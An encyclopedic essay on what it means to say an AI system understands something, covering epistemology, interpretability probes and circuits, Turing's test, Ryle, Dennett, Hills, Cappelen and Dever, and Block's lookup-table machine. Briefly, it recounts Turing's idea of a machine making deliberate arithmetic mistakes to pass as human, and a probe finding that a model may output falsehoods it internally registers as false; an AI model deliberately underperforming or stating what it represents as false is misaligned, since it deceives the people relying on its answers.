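# Criteria for saying that an AI system understands

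## What it means to say that a machine understands something

Machine understanding is the real or supposed capacity of an artificial system to understand something, such as a language, a game, a disease or a person. Developers, journalists and users say every day that AI systems understand things, usually because of what the systems do and increasingly because of what researchers find inside them. Someone who believes that a program understands a subject will expect it to handle untested cases and will rely on it accordingly. A claim that a system understands something is called an attribution of understanding, and what the system is said to understand is the target of the attribution.

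Researchers have no agreed criterion for saying that a machine understands something, and the evidence is only part of the problem. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces many of the disputes to different assumptions about what understanding requires, so two people can accept the same test results and reach opposite conclusions. Stating the criteria does not show whether a system meets them, as the paper acknowledges, but it does show which observations would be relevant. A review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, *Machine understanding* (2026), sets out the main options without choosing among them.

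### Understanding, knowledge, intelligence and experience

Most of the careful work on the word "understanding" comes from epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, and it starts by contrasting understanding with knowing separate facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the example of a student who memorises many facts from a textbook but still understands very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) observes that a person can know that it is raining while knowing hardly anything about why it rains or when it will stop. Nobody understands quantum mechanics or the American Civil War by knowing isolated facts in this way.

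The philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig separates three uses of the verb "understand." Someone can understand *that* a meeting starts at two, which is close to knowing it; understand *why* a house burned down; or understand a whole subject, such as politics. When people say that a machine understands something, they mostly mean the third kind. For Kvanvig, this kind of understanding requires a grasp of the explanatory and conceptual connections among pieces of information. Other philosophers locate the connections in the world rather than among a person's beliefs, so that understanding means grasping how things cause or, more generally, depend on one another.

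*Understanding* (Grimm, 2009) gives an example that shows how one could test for understanding. A woman's knee knocks a café table and her coffee spills. Someone who did not see it hears from a reliable witness that the knock caused the spill, and so knows the cause. That person may still not know whether a harder knock would also have spilled the coffee, or whether it would have spilled with no knock at all. Understanding why the coffee spilled seems to involve being able to answer such questions. Woodward (1997) had already made these "what if things had been different" questions central to his account of explanation, in which a good explanation shows how the outcome would change if the conditions changed. A car mechanic who understands engines can say how altering one part of an engine she has never seen would affect the rest.

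The debate about machines mostly takes for granted that understanding is a relation between a system and a target in which the system grasps how the target's parts depend on one another. The difficulty is in the word "grasps", which philosophers often leave as a metaphor, a habit criticized in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For understanding why something is so, Alison Hills defines grasping as a set of six abilities, including explaining the matter in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case. Kareem Khalifa thinks the abilities involved in grasping are ordinary, since the routine testing of scientific explanations already requires them.

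Understanding comes in degrees, more plainly than knowledge does. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, uses the example of why the Earth orbits the Sun. A child who answers that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round may count as understanding this in a classroom but not in an astrophysics seminar, even though the child knows the same thing in both places. A yes or no answer to "does it understand?" therefore leaves out the standard that the speaker has in mind.

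Understanding may also be compatible with some falsehood. Copernicus wrongly held that the Earth travels in a circle, but Catherine Elgin counts his theory as an advance in understanding over Ptolemy's. Duncan Pritchard responds to such cases by arguing that a scientist who knowingly uses a simplification need not believe anything false.

Understanding differs from intelligence in that it is always understanding of something. We can call a system intelligent without naming a subject, but a system might understand chess and nothing else. Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges text with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a machine, offers a criterion for intelligence. Chen and colleagues point out that turning it into a criterion for understanding is a further step.

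The relation between understanding and consciousness is more contested. Henk de Regt has argued that the feeling of understanding, the "aha!", is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and the psychologist Frank Keil has found that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift when they do not. Understanding might still require some other kind of experience. A person who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth seems to gain something from seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn, and philosophers disagree about whether the gain is more of the same understanding or a kind that beings without experience could never have.

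### Which system, and which target

Chen and colleagues write every attribution of understanding in the form "S understands T", where S is a system and T is a target. A large language model is a program that has learned from huge quantities of text to predict how a text continues. Specifying S takes some care with such a model because questions about it can concern any of four levels. The examples below use GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023.

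| Level | What it picks out | Example | Human parallel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base system | A technique or architecture in general | Do large language models understand language? | Do human beings understand language? |
| Trained system | A particular model after training, with its settings frozen | Does GPT-4 understand English? | Do graduates of a certain language school understand English? |
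| Embedded system | A trained model with outside resources to draw on as it runs | Does GPT-4 understand logic problems when a person guides it step by step? | Do graduates understand logic when they have pencil and paper? |
| Distributed system | The model and its resources as one unit | Do GPT-4 and the person guiding it, together, understand logic problems? | Does the scientific community understand consciousness? |

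The embedded and distributed rows can describe the same equipment. In the embedded row, the model is said to understand with help from the other parts, while in the distributed row the whole system is said to understand, even if no part does. The same question of where the understanding resides arises for a game program that combines a trained network with a search through possible future moves.

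The relevant evidence also depends on whether the claim is about one model, a class of models, or a larger system. One model's failure on a grammar test is weak evidence about language models as a class. If a model succeeded only because a person gave it hints, that success is weak evidence about the model alone. A commercial product presented as a single model may internally pass each query to one of several models, so an outsider may only be able to make a claim about the product as a whole.

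The target also needs to be specified. "Language" might mean the meanings of words or the syntax of English, and a system could do well on one and badly on the other. Understanding a programming language may not be the same sort of thing as understanding a person. Besides a system and a target, a claim of understanding has a scope, which is the range of cases and conditions it covers. Much overclaiming consists of testing a system on a narrow range and then making a claim that covers a wider one.

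### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

A small thought experiment from Chen and colleagues shows how people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about its understanding. Two programs predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. The first, LOOK-UP, is a lookup table: a stored list of inputs with their answers, which the program uses without any further computation. Its list holds observations of how far an object fell in one second, in two seconds, and so on. The second program, EQUATION, calculates the distance from Newton's laws:

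d = 0.5 × g × t²

Here t is the time in seconds and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the ground. For a fall of two seconds, EQUATION returns 0.5 × 9.8 × 4, or 19.6 metres. The formula leaves out air resistance, so LOOK-UP can be more accurate for times that are on the list. On one imagined test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%.

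A Dr Benchmark could say that LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding of falling objects, on the ground that doing well on the test is at least part of what understanding is. A Dr Decode could choose EQUATION, because its internal structure captures something about how falling works that is at best implicit in a list of distances. They disagree about whether the two percentages help to *constitute* understanding, as Dr Benchmark thinks, or are only *evidence* of it, roughly as a fever is evidence of an infection. If Dr Decode is right, direct examination of a system can override its score.

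More testing reduces the disagreement but doesn't settle it. When asked how far an object falls in 2.5 seconds, EQUATION returns 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP fails because it has no entry for that time. Someone who holds that understanding consists in performance can now also favour EQUATION, provided that performance on new cases counts. Both scientists would then agree on EQUATION, but would still disagree about whether its success on new cases is its understanding or a sign of it.

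EQUATION does better on Woodward's questions because its formula gives the way distance depends on time, so that doubling the time always quadruples the fall. The numbers on LOOK-UP's list may follow nearly the same pattern, but the program doesn't use it. EQUATION is also limited. Its only input is a time, so it can't account for thicker air or weaker gravity unless someone rewrites it. Saying that EQUATION has a deeper understanding than LOOK-UP only compares the two, and one can say it without believing that a line of algebra understands gravity.

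LOOK-UP resembles well-known thought experiments in philosophy, including Ned Block's imaginary machine that mimics intelligence from stored tables and John Searle's Chinese Room, where a person answers Chinese messages by following a rule book. The bar exam is a more practical case. A law graduate's high mark is good evidence of legal understanding, because in people such marks tend to go with relevant knowledge, experience and an ability to handle unfamiliar problems. Chen and colleagues cite a figure that places GPT-4's score in the top tenth. Inferring understanding from a mark relies on assumptions about human candidates, so anyone who makes the same inference about a machine needs some reason to think those assumptions still hold.

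### What could make an attribution true

The two scientists represent two families of views. On a *model-based account*, understanding consists in a system's inner representations and procedures. Many researchers who take this view look for a world model, an inner representation that matches the domain's structure and that the system uses. The requirement of use matters because few people would say that somebody understands Newton's law of gravitation if he regularly misapplies it, even if a scan showed that his brain encoded the law.

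*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) sets three conditions for a system to understand a property of a target. The system must contain a good enough model of real regularities, stable principles must connect that model to the target, and the model must allow reliable prediction. Freeborn thinks that present-day systems often meet this standard but fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding, in part because what they have learned unifies its subject only weakly. The third condition is about performance, and definitions commonly combine conditions of this kind with conditions about what is inside the system.

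On an *ability-based account*, understanding consists in what a system can do, whatever goes on inside it. Supporters differ over which abilities count, such as making predictions, solving problems, answering what-if questions or recognising new instances. All of them must infer a general ability from a finite record of performance. If EQUATION predicts falls in a vacuum perfectly, does it understand falling objects, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum? Further tests can refine the answer, but a general ability always covers cases that no one has tested, which is one reason why even people who care only about abilities may want to examine a system's internal workings.

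Two further requirements can be added to either account. One concerns *causal history*, which Chen and colleagues call etiology. The model or the ability must have come about through the right kind of contact with the target. Suppose a program sorts photographs and labels one of them "class 949". The label stands for strawberries because the people who prepared the training photographs were looking at strawberries.

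A hypothetical AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex from many conversations. It has never dealt with a second person called Alex, who is so similar that conversations with her would have left it in exactly the same state. Anyone who says that the program understands the first Alex but not the second must be relying on its history, because its inner state and behaviour are the same either way. Such questions are about grounding, the connection between a system's symbols or inner states and the things they are about.

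The other possible addition is *conscious experience*. This requirement is most appealing when the thing to be understood is a person, since one may doubt that anybody fully understands a grieving friend without some experience of what grief is like. It is hard to apply to a machine because there is no widely accepted way to measure experience.

The additions apply unevenly to the two predictors. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, it has a direct connection to objects falling through air on Earth. That might support saying that it understands something narrow, though hardly that it understands gravity. The example gives no history for EQUATION. Experience provides no obvious way to rank the two.

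The choice among these criteria can matter a good deal outside philosophy. Chen and colleagues imagine a dispute over whether an AI system understands anxiety. One scientist has found inner layers that correspond to key features of anxiety, another points to excellent test scores, a third points to the system's training and its interactions in the world, and a fourth asks whether it has ever felt anxious. They could argue indefinitely, and the outcome might determine whether a program should prescribe medication. The proposed remedy is to begin by specifying the system and its level, the target, and the account of understanding being used, with any additions. The next step is to check that the evidence is of the kind the account requires and as broad as the claim, and to narrow the claim if it is not, before giving a verdict.

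Which account of understanding people choose will probably depend on their purpose. Users of a tool may only need it to perform well. People who study a chess program to learn from it have more reason to care about its inner workings, and for a companion or a therapist, its history and experience may matter too.

### Inside a neural network

Whether understanding consists of a system's inner workings or they are only a guide to its untested abilities, someone has to find out what those workings are. This is hard for current AI systems because nobody writes them by hand. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons. Each unit receives numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The result, called the unit's activation, feeds into later layers. A large network has billions of weights.

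Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) illustrates one common scheme, which splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each token into a list of numbers, and its layers adjust those numbers based on the surrounding text, so that an earlier mention of baseball can remove the word "bat"'s associations with animals. The network then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and shifts the network's weights slightly to make that token more likely, repeating this over an enormous body of text. Developers usually add further training, for instance to make the model follow instructions or favour answers that human raters prefer.

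This training method determines what the network gets better at, but not how the network does it. Memorised passages and general procedures could both lower the error. Interpretability research tries to find out which of them a trained network contains.

Attempts to explain what single neurons do have had discouraging results. In one project that Keller and Eisenmann describe, researchers had GPT-4 write short explanations of what made neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model, respond. The explanations fitted well for more than a thousand neurons but failed for the vast majority. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look instead for *features*, patterns of activity across many neurons that stand for something. If a layer has n neurons, its activations at a given moment are a list of n numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space of n dimensions. A feature is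 usually a direction in that space, and the further the point lies along it, the more strongly the feature is present.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from the activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the products and outputs yes if the total passes a threshold. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, whose work Keller and Eisenmann summarise, gathered activations from Llama-3-8B, a small language model, as it processed true and false statements. A classifier using activations from layer 12, with some preparatory steps, distinguished unseen true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. Keller and Eisenmann infer that the model has determined whether a statement is true by its middle layers, even when it goes on to output something false. The probe alone supports only the weaker claim that a classifier can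 read this information from the activations, whether or not the network uses it.

A *circuit* is a set of components that together carry out a procedure. Researchers at Anthropic traced which features fed into which when the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. A model that had merely stored "Austin" as the answer to that question would not have needed the intermediate step.

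Researchers test such a reading with an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the activations, and check whether the output changes as predicted. If the network uses the middle step, replacing the activity for Texas with the activity for California should change the answer from Austin to Sacramento. If the answer stays the same, the proposed circuit may be wrong, or a second route through the network may lead to the same answer. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) allows for such additional routes in its definition of understanding.

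## The view that the right behaviour is enough

People who hold that the right behaviour is enough think a machine that does as well as a pupil on a teacher's tests has the same claim to understand. To find out whether a pupil understands fractions, a teacher sets him a problem he hasn't seen, asks how he got his answer, and perhaps changes one of the numbers, all without examining his brain. Some who hold this view, such as the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, think that understanding consists of abilities. Others think only that such behaviour is very strong evidence of understanding, strong enough that nobody normally needs to look inside.

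### Turing's oral examination

Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to deserve discussion. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), he replaced it with a question about a game. An interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and must work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questioning.

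Players in Turing's imitation game type their answers, so their looks and voices don't affect the result, and the questions can be about almost anything. Turing's samples include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and an addition, which the respondent takes thirty seconds to answer and gets wrong. He explains later in the paper that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because its accuracy would give it away. The game therefore rewards resemblance to a person, which isn't the same as competence. Turing conceded that a machine might fail because it thought very differently from a person, but he saw no need to worry about this if a machine could pass.

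The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had objected that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. By that standard, no one could know that other people think either. In practice people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks" rather than argue about it, and Turing saw no good reason to withhold this convention from a machine that could sustain a conversation.

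This is a good answer to a demand for certainty. It gives less support to the claim that conversation alone is enough to judge by, because people who credit one another with thought also know that they have similar bodies and upbringings. Someone could accept that other people think and still ask for more than conversation from a machine.

Turing's paper is mostly about thinking, but one passage concerns understanding directly. He pointed out that examiners already use a version of his game, the oral examination, to find out whether a student really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagined a machine being examined on a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says that nobody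 wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day. A recording of somebody reading a sonnet could not sustain this exchange, because each question depends on the previous answer.

### Ryle on dispositions

Ryle had given this way of thinking a philosophical basis a year earlier in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He argued that many words for mental qualities describe dispositions, which are tendencies to do certain things in certain conditions. A glass is brittle even if nobody ever hits it, because calling it brittle means that it would break if somebody did. Similarly, for Ryle, understanding chess is being ready to do many things, such as meet an unfamiliar threat, object to an illegal move or explain a sacrifice, rather than a further hidden event behind the moves.

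On this view, one success proves little. Ryle described a drunk chess player who happens to make the one move that wrecks his opponent's plan. The spectators attribute the move to luck if most of his other moves make no sense, if he probably wouldn't repeat it in the same position, and if he can't say what it was for. They can judge this without knowing what went on in his head, but they need to consider what he would do in situations that haven't arisen.

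Ryle also argued that intelligence could not consist in consulting inner rules before acting. A person can consult a rule well or badly, so consulting it intelligently would require consulting another rule, and so on without end. At some point the intelligence must lie in how the person acts. This argument refutes the idea that every intelligent act needs a prior act of theorising. It doesn't rule out the idea that understanding depends on a particular kind of inner organisation, which the person need not consult.

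*AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies several theories of mind to language agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose their actions and that store their plans and memories in ordinary language. These agents can have beliefs and desires on a dispositional view, which defines both wholly by dispositions to behave and think. A theory that requires internal workings to resemble those of humans may exclude them.

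### Predicting a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Ryle's former student Daniel Dennett imagines a person playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. She has three strategies, which he calls stances.

From the *physical stance*, she would work out the next move from the state of the hardware and the laws of physics. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables. In practice, people use the physical stance mainly for breakdowns, as when they predict that a machine will do nothing because it isn't plugged in. From the *design stance*, she would ignore the hardware and follow the program's instructions, assuming that everything works as designed. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complicated for this, even for the people who wrote them.

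That leaves the *intentional stance*. The player assumes that the machine will do whatever is most rational, and she makes her prediction in four steps:

1. She assigns the machine goals, such as giving checkmate, winning pieces and defending its own, with some idea of their relative importance.
2. She adds the constraints, which here are the rules of chess.
3. She decides what information the machine has. It has the current position, and it may also have information about her, for instance that she can't see four moves ahead or that she is too fond of exchanging knights for bishops.
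4. She works out the best move given all of this, and predicts that the machine will make it.

Suppose a chess player has just attacked a computer's queen and only one square is safe. She doesn't need to know anything about the program to expect the queen to move there. Her prediction can fail if the machine malfunctions or has a design flaw, if no single move is best, or if she isn't good enough at chess to find the best one. Dennett called such predictions precarious but was impressed by how often they came true.

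From here, Dennett says, it is a small step to call the machine's information its beliefs and its goals its desires. To have information in this sense, the machine must be able to use it to guide what it does, not just store it. A man who owns an encyclopedia in a language he can't read has its contents in a way, but he can't act on them. Dennett writes about belief and desire rather than understanding, though his method extends to it fairly naturally. A player who predicts the machine's moves by assuming it knows which pieces protect which others is already treating it as understanding how the parts of a position depend on one another.

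In 1971 Dennett did not claim that the computer really had beliefs. He called the choice of stance pragmatic and said that anyone could refuse to adopt it and still lose to the computer at chess. He also described the rationality of a machine that only plays chess as "pinched and artificial".

### Why Dennett thinks the patterns are real

If attributed beliefs were only a convenience, saying that a computer wants to save its queen would be like saying that a car doesn't want to start. Dennett's later essay "True Believers" argues that attributed beliefs are more than that. He imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. A human hears a woman on the telephone asking her husband, who is bringing his boss home to dinner, to buy wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. The Martians reach the same prediction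 by an enormous calculation about particles, and the human's success looks to them like a miracle.

The Martians are missing something true about the world. If one road had been closed, the husband would have taken another, and if the shop had run out of one wine, he would have bought a different one. The physical events would have differed a great deal, but the car would still have arrived with two people and a bottle. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces a passage in which Dennett says that there are patterns in human affairs that impose themselves "with great vigor" and absorb such variations. He holds that these patterns exist whether or not anybody looks for them, but that only someone who takes the intentional stance can see them.

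In his 1991 paper "Real Patterns", Dennett argued that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list of them. For a chess computer, "it protects its queen" replaces a very long list of circuit states, and it applies equally to a machine built from different parts. The short description will sometimes be wrong because it leaves out detail. Dennett also accepted that two people might describe the same behaviour with different sets of beliefs, each making some errors, with no further fact to determine which of them was right. Philosophers who think of beliefs as definite items inside the head find this hard to accept. But on Dennett's account an attribution can still be plainly mistaken, because most descriptions of a system's aims and information would predict its behaviour very badly.

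### Hills's six abilities

Predictive success shows that it is useful to treat a system as having beliefs, but it doesn't establish which abilities amount to understanding. Alison Hills is more specific, listing six abilities for understanding why something is so. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* describes the idea underlying them as cognitive control, a mastery of how a fact relates to the reasons for it. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this kind of understanding with a rejected job applicant. The table extends that example by supposing that a company turned down an applicant for a driving job because she had no licence.

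| Ability | In the example | Testing it in a machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow someone else's explanation | Take in the manager's account of the decision | Only indirectly, through what the machine can do afterwards |
| Explain the matter in one's own words | Say why she was turned down | Easy to ask for, but the wording may come from similar explanations in training |
| Infer the fact from the reason | Learn that she has no licence and conclude that the company will reject her | Easy, though memory may be enough |
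| Do the same in a similar case | Conclude that the company will also reject a man whose licence has expired | Good test, since the tester can invent the case |
| Give the reason when told the fact | Find the cause of the rejection in her file | Good test if the file contains other possible reasons |
| Do the same in a similar case | Explain why a hospital turned down an unregistered nurse | Good test, for the same reason as the other invented case |

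A tester can assess all six abilities through questions and answers, which suits language models. The two that concern similar cases are the most informative, because a system that has only stored the original explanation should fail there. The tester has to choose cases different enough from the original that the system can't answer from memory, but not so different that a failure may only show that it lacks some other knowledge.

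Other philosophers have proposed further abilities, several of which Speith and colleagues collect. Stephen Grimm includes answering what-if questions, like those about the spilled coffee. Henk de Regt includes making predictions, and Kareem Khalifa includes judging between competing explanations. Kristinn Thórisson and colleagues designed a list for testing any agent, human or artificial. The agent should be able to predict a phenomenon, achieve goals that involve it, explain it and re-create it. Speith and colleagues are interested in how well people understand AI systems. They favour abilities largely because researchers can measure them, and they say they are not defining understanding. A person can use such a list as a practical test without believing that understanding consists only of passing it.

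### Cappelen and Dever's case for language models

Cappelen and Dever (2025) make the boldest recent claims of this kind in *Going Whole Hog*. They argue that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, which understands what people say to it and has beliefs, desires, intentions and plans. They set aside the question of consciousness as too hard.

Their argument has two premises. The first is the observation that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it correctly, and that it also plans weekends, edits drafts and corrects itself when a user points out that it has named the wrong author for a book. The second is that mental features are connected, so having some implies having others. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean, and anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it and so believes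 them. Answering is also an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. Together, the premises imply that ChatGPT has most of the features of a mind.

Cappelen and Dever treat conversation as evidence of mental states, not as what constitutes them, so they are not defining understanding by behaviour. They therefore argue that a thought experiment about a system that behaves like a person but understands nothing shows only that the evidence could mislead. Similarly, if somebody finds Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, the bare possibility that he is innocent is no reason to stop suspecting him. On their view, a critic has to name a feature that the imaginary system lacks, show that understanding requires it, and show that language models lack it too.

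On this view, people can observe that an AI system understands without first defining understanding, just as Mandarin speakers can find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin by talking to her for a while, without settling what a language is. Cappelen and Dever think that people are extremely good at telling things with minds from things without them, and would put the success rate at "well over 99%" if pressed. Some people briefly believed that ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed a few simple rules, understood them, but longer conversations showed that it didn't. Users of current models have had very long conversations with them and still say that the models understand them. They also seem to mean this literally. A programmer who says that ChatGPT found her error will point to the line, whereas a man who says that his refrigerator is angry will take it back if someone asks whether refrigerators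 can be angry.

The claim about reliability is the weak point. People built up this record with other people and animals, and until recently only humans could converse fluently. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge in a footnote that people may really be detecting other people, in which case the record would provide little evidence about machines. They doubt this, partly because readers readily accept that very strange fictional creatures have minds. That is weak support, since writers usually make it clear that such creatures have minds.

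*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* also challenges the network premise. It argues that inferring other competences from one works for people because their abilities tend to go together, but is hazardous for language models, which may explain a concept well and then fail to apply it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) credits current models with "substantial functional understanding in bounded domains" because they generalise and reason in multiple steps, but denies that this is evidence of agency or experience. Cappelen and Dever regard accepting only some of these inferences as special pleading, because everyone treats a person's correct answers as evidence of knowledge. That charge would be fair if nothing distinguished people from language models. Evidence that models can have one ability without the others that usually accompany it in people would be a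 reason to treat them differently.

### The behaviour that counts

All of these authors except Cappelen and Dever look for success beyond the cases a system has already met. Turing's examiner asks questions that nobody could have scripted, Ryle's spectators ask what the player would do if the position came up again, and Hills requires correct conclusions about similar cases. Transfer, which means using in one setting what one learned in another, is a more demanding version of the same requirement. Turing, Ryle and Hills also value explanation, though none of them would accept a fluent explanation by itself. Grimm's account explicitly includes answers to what-if (counterfactual) questions, and Ryle's includes them implicitly, since a disposition is a fact about what would happen.

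Cappelen and Dever ask for much less. They take an ordinary correct answer as enough to begin with, unless there is evidence to the contrary. They also give failures little weight, since children talk nonsense and adults reason badly, yet nobody doubts that they have minds. This is reasonable when the question is whether a system has a mind at all. It helps less with a narrower claim, such as that a model understands kidney disease, because the pattern of failures is a large part of what a doctor needs to know.

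### The thermostat objection

A Lancaster University course page quotes Stephen Stich, who reads Dennett as counting any object as an intentional system if people can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it will act rationally. A thermostat seems to qualify. If we assume that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes that the room is at 18, we can predict that it will turn on the heating, and we will nearly always be right. If this is enough for having beliefs, then having beliefs is no achievement, and the same might be true of understanding.

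One reply is that the intentional stance adds nothing in the case of a thermostat, because Dennett recommended it for systems that are impractical to predict in other ways, and anyone can predict a thermostat from its design. But this reply makes whether a system has beliefs depend on who is predicting it. A chess computer would lose its beliefs as soon as somebody could follow its program, and people would have no beliefs according to Martians who could predict them from physics alone. That fits badly with Dennett's claim that the patterns the stance picks out are real.

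Dennett has a better reply in "True Believers", where he imagines improving the thermostat step by step. It gets a camera that can spot shivering occupants, then enough geography to infer that a house in Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and then the ability to order fuel. The original device has few connections to the world, and the same part could just as well control a water tank, so nothing makes its state a belief about room temperature in particular. With each addition, fewer interpretations fit. Dennett finds no exact point at which real belief begins. *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), a note in a computer file with the initials of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, also rejects the demand for a precise point, on the ground that concepts such as belief have meaning only within approximate theories.

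The gradual answer works better for understanding than for belief. A thermostat reacts to a single quantity. It can't say what would happen if someone opened a window or the boiler failed, and it behaves the same way in both cases. By the standards of Hills or Grimm, it doesn't understand heating, even if it believes, in some thin sense, that the room is cold.

### A machine that has seen the answers

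The assumptions behind a human exam mark can fail for a language model, because its training text may have included the questions or close variants of them. A high score might reflect memory or a shortcut, meaning a rule that gives right answers only while some incidental pattern holds. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* points out that two models could both score 95% on a test of medical diagnosis yet deserve very different degrees of trust.

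Testers can write new questions, change the details of old ones and follow up as Turing's examiner does. These tests should expose memorised answers, much as a time missing from its list exposed LOOK-UP, and a supporter of the behavioural view can welcome them. But a doctor with an unusual case needs to know whether the model's past successes extend to this patient. Those successes help her only if they include relevantly similar cases. Judging which cases are similar requires knowing how the disease works, which is what she hoped to learn from the model.

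Cappelen and Dever question whether recall and understanding exclude each other. Critics of language models often cite Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by stamping its hoof but was responding to its trainer's posture. Cappelen and Dever imagine a Clever Mathematician, who proves theorems by watching his colleagues' faces and adjusting each step to their reactions. If he can prove lemmas this way and then use them in new theorems, they think, he is doing mathematics by an odd method. Likewise, a model that makes plans by roughly recalling how people talk about plans may really be planning. They still deny that Clever Hans could add, because the horse could produce only a small range of responses to a small range of cues.

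This makes flexibility the deciding factor. Testers can investigate it, but one of Cappelen and Dever's own examples shows how hard the results can be to interpret. In a familiar puzzle, a farmer must ferry a fox, a chicken and some grain across a river in a small boat. When the puzzle gave the farmer a boat large enough for everything, an early version of ChatGPT still produced a complicated series of crossings. When it was told to read carefully and not to assume that it had seen the puzzle before, it answered that the farmer could take everything across in one trip. Cappelen and Dever compare it to an inattentive student. A critic could reply that the added instruction revealed that the usual answer was wrong. Varying the puzzle many times without such hints would help to decide between these interpretations. It would not expose Ned Block's imaginary machine, though, because that machine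 stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation.

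## The view that inner organisation decides

Some people hold that a system could answer sensibly in every possible conversation and still understand nothing, because understanding depends on how the system produces its answers. Ned Block gave the best-known argument for this view, using an imaginary machine.

### A machine that stores every conversation

The thought experiment dates from 1981, when Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a team of programmers with a very large grant. They list every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour and keep the ones that read as a conversation in which at least one party always replies sensibly. To give the replies a consistent personality, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine then works like this:

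1. A judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

The machine gives a sensible reply to whatever the judge types, but it only matches strings, and Block credits it with "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of the pun and put it in that conversation. Block calls his conclusion psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. He writes about intelligence, by which he means the possession of thought or reason, but the argument also applies to understanding. The machine would pass Turing's oral examination on the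 sonnet because its list would include the exchange about a winter's day.

One objection is that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent", since people ordinarily judge intelligence by performance. He answers with an example in which Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, black against one and white against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. Jones's play is brilliant, but anyone who learns his method stops giving him credit for it. The ordinary concept of intelligence therefore already allows that performance can mislead.

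The argument doesn't require a thinking machine to work as people do. Block imagines Martians who behave just like humans but whose minds are engineered differently, and he says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He rules out only one way of producing good answers. He also admits that he can't say much about the "richness" of processing that his machine lacks.

### How large the table would have to be

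Nobody could build this machine. Suppose that a vocabulary contains 100,000 tokens and that a conversation fills 1,000 positions. Each position can hold any of 10⁵ tokens, so the number of possible strings is:

(10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰

Most of the possible 1,000-token strings are gibberish, but discarding those hardly helps. If only ten tokens made sense at each position, 10¹⁰⁰⁰ strings would remain. If only two did, there would still be about 10³⁰¹, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The programmers could save space by storing a single reply to each remark, but if the judge writes half the tokens and may type anything, they still need a reply for each of 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible inputs. Block's rough estimate, for a conversation of a hundred 20-word sentences, is 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings.

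Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. The claim that intelligence *is* the capacity to reply sensibly is about the concept, so a coherent counterexample refutes it whether or not anyone could build the machine. Block also considers an amended definition, on which a system must reply sensibly without needing resources that grow exponentially with the length of the task. This would exclude the giant table by putting a condition on the inner processing, so anyone who adopts it concedes his main point.

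Size matters much more when the question is what good behaviour shows about a real system. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so even at one bit per conversation it could store almost none of those 10³⁰¹ conversations. If it still replies sensibly across a wide range of conversations that nobody chose to suit it, that is strong evidence that it compresses, meaning that it produces many of its replies from a description far shorter than a list of them.

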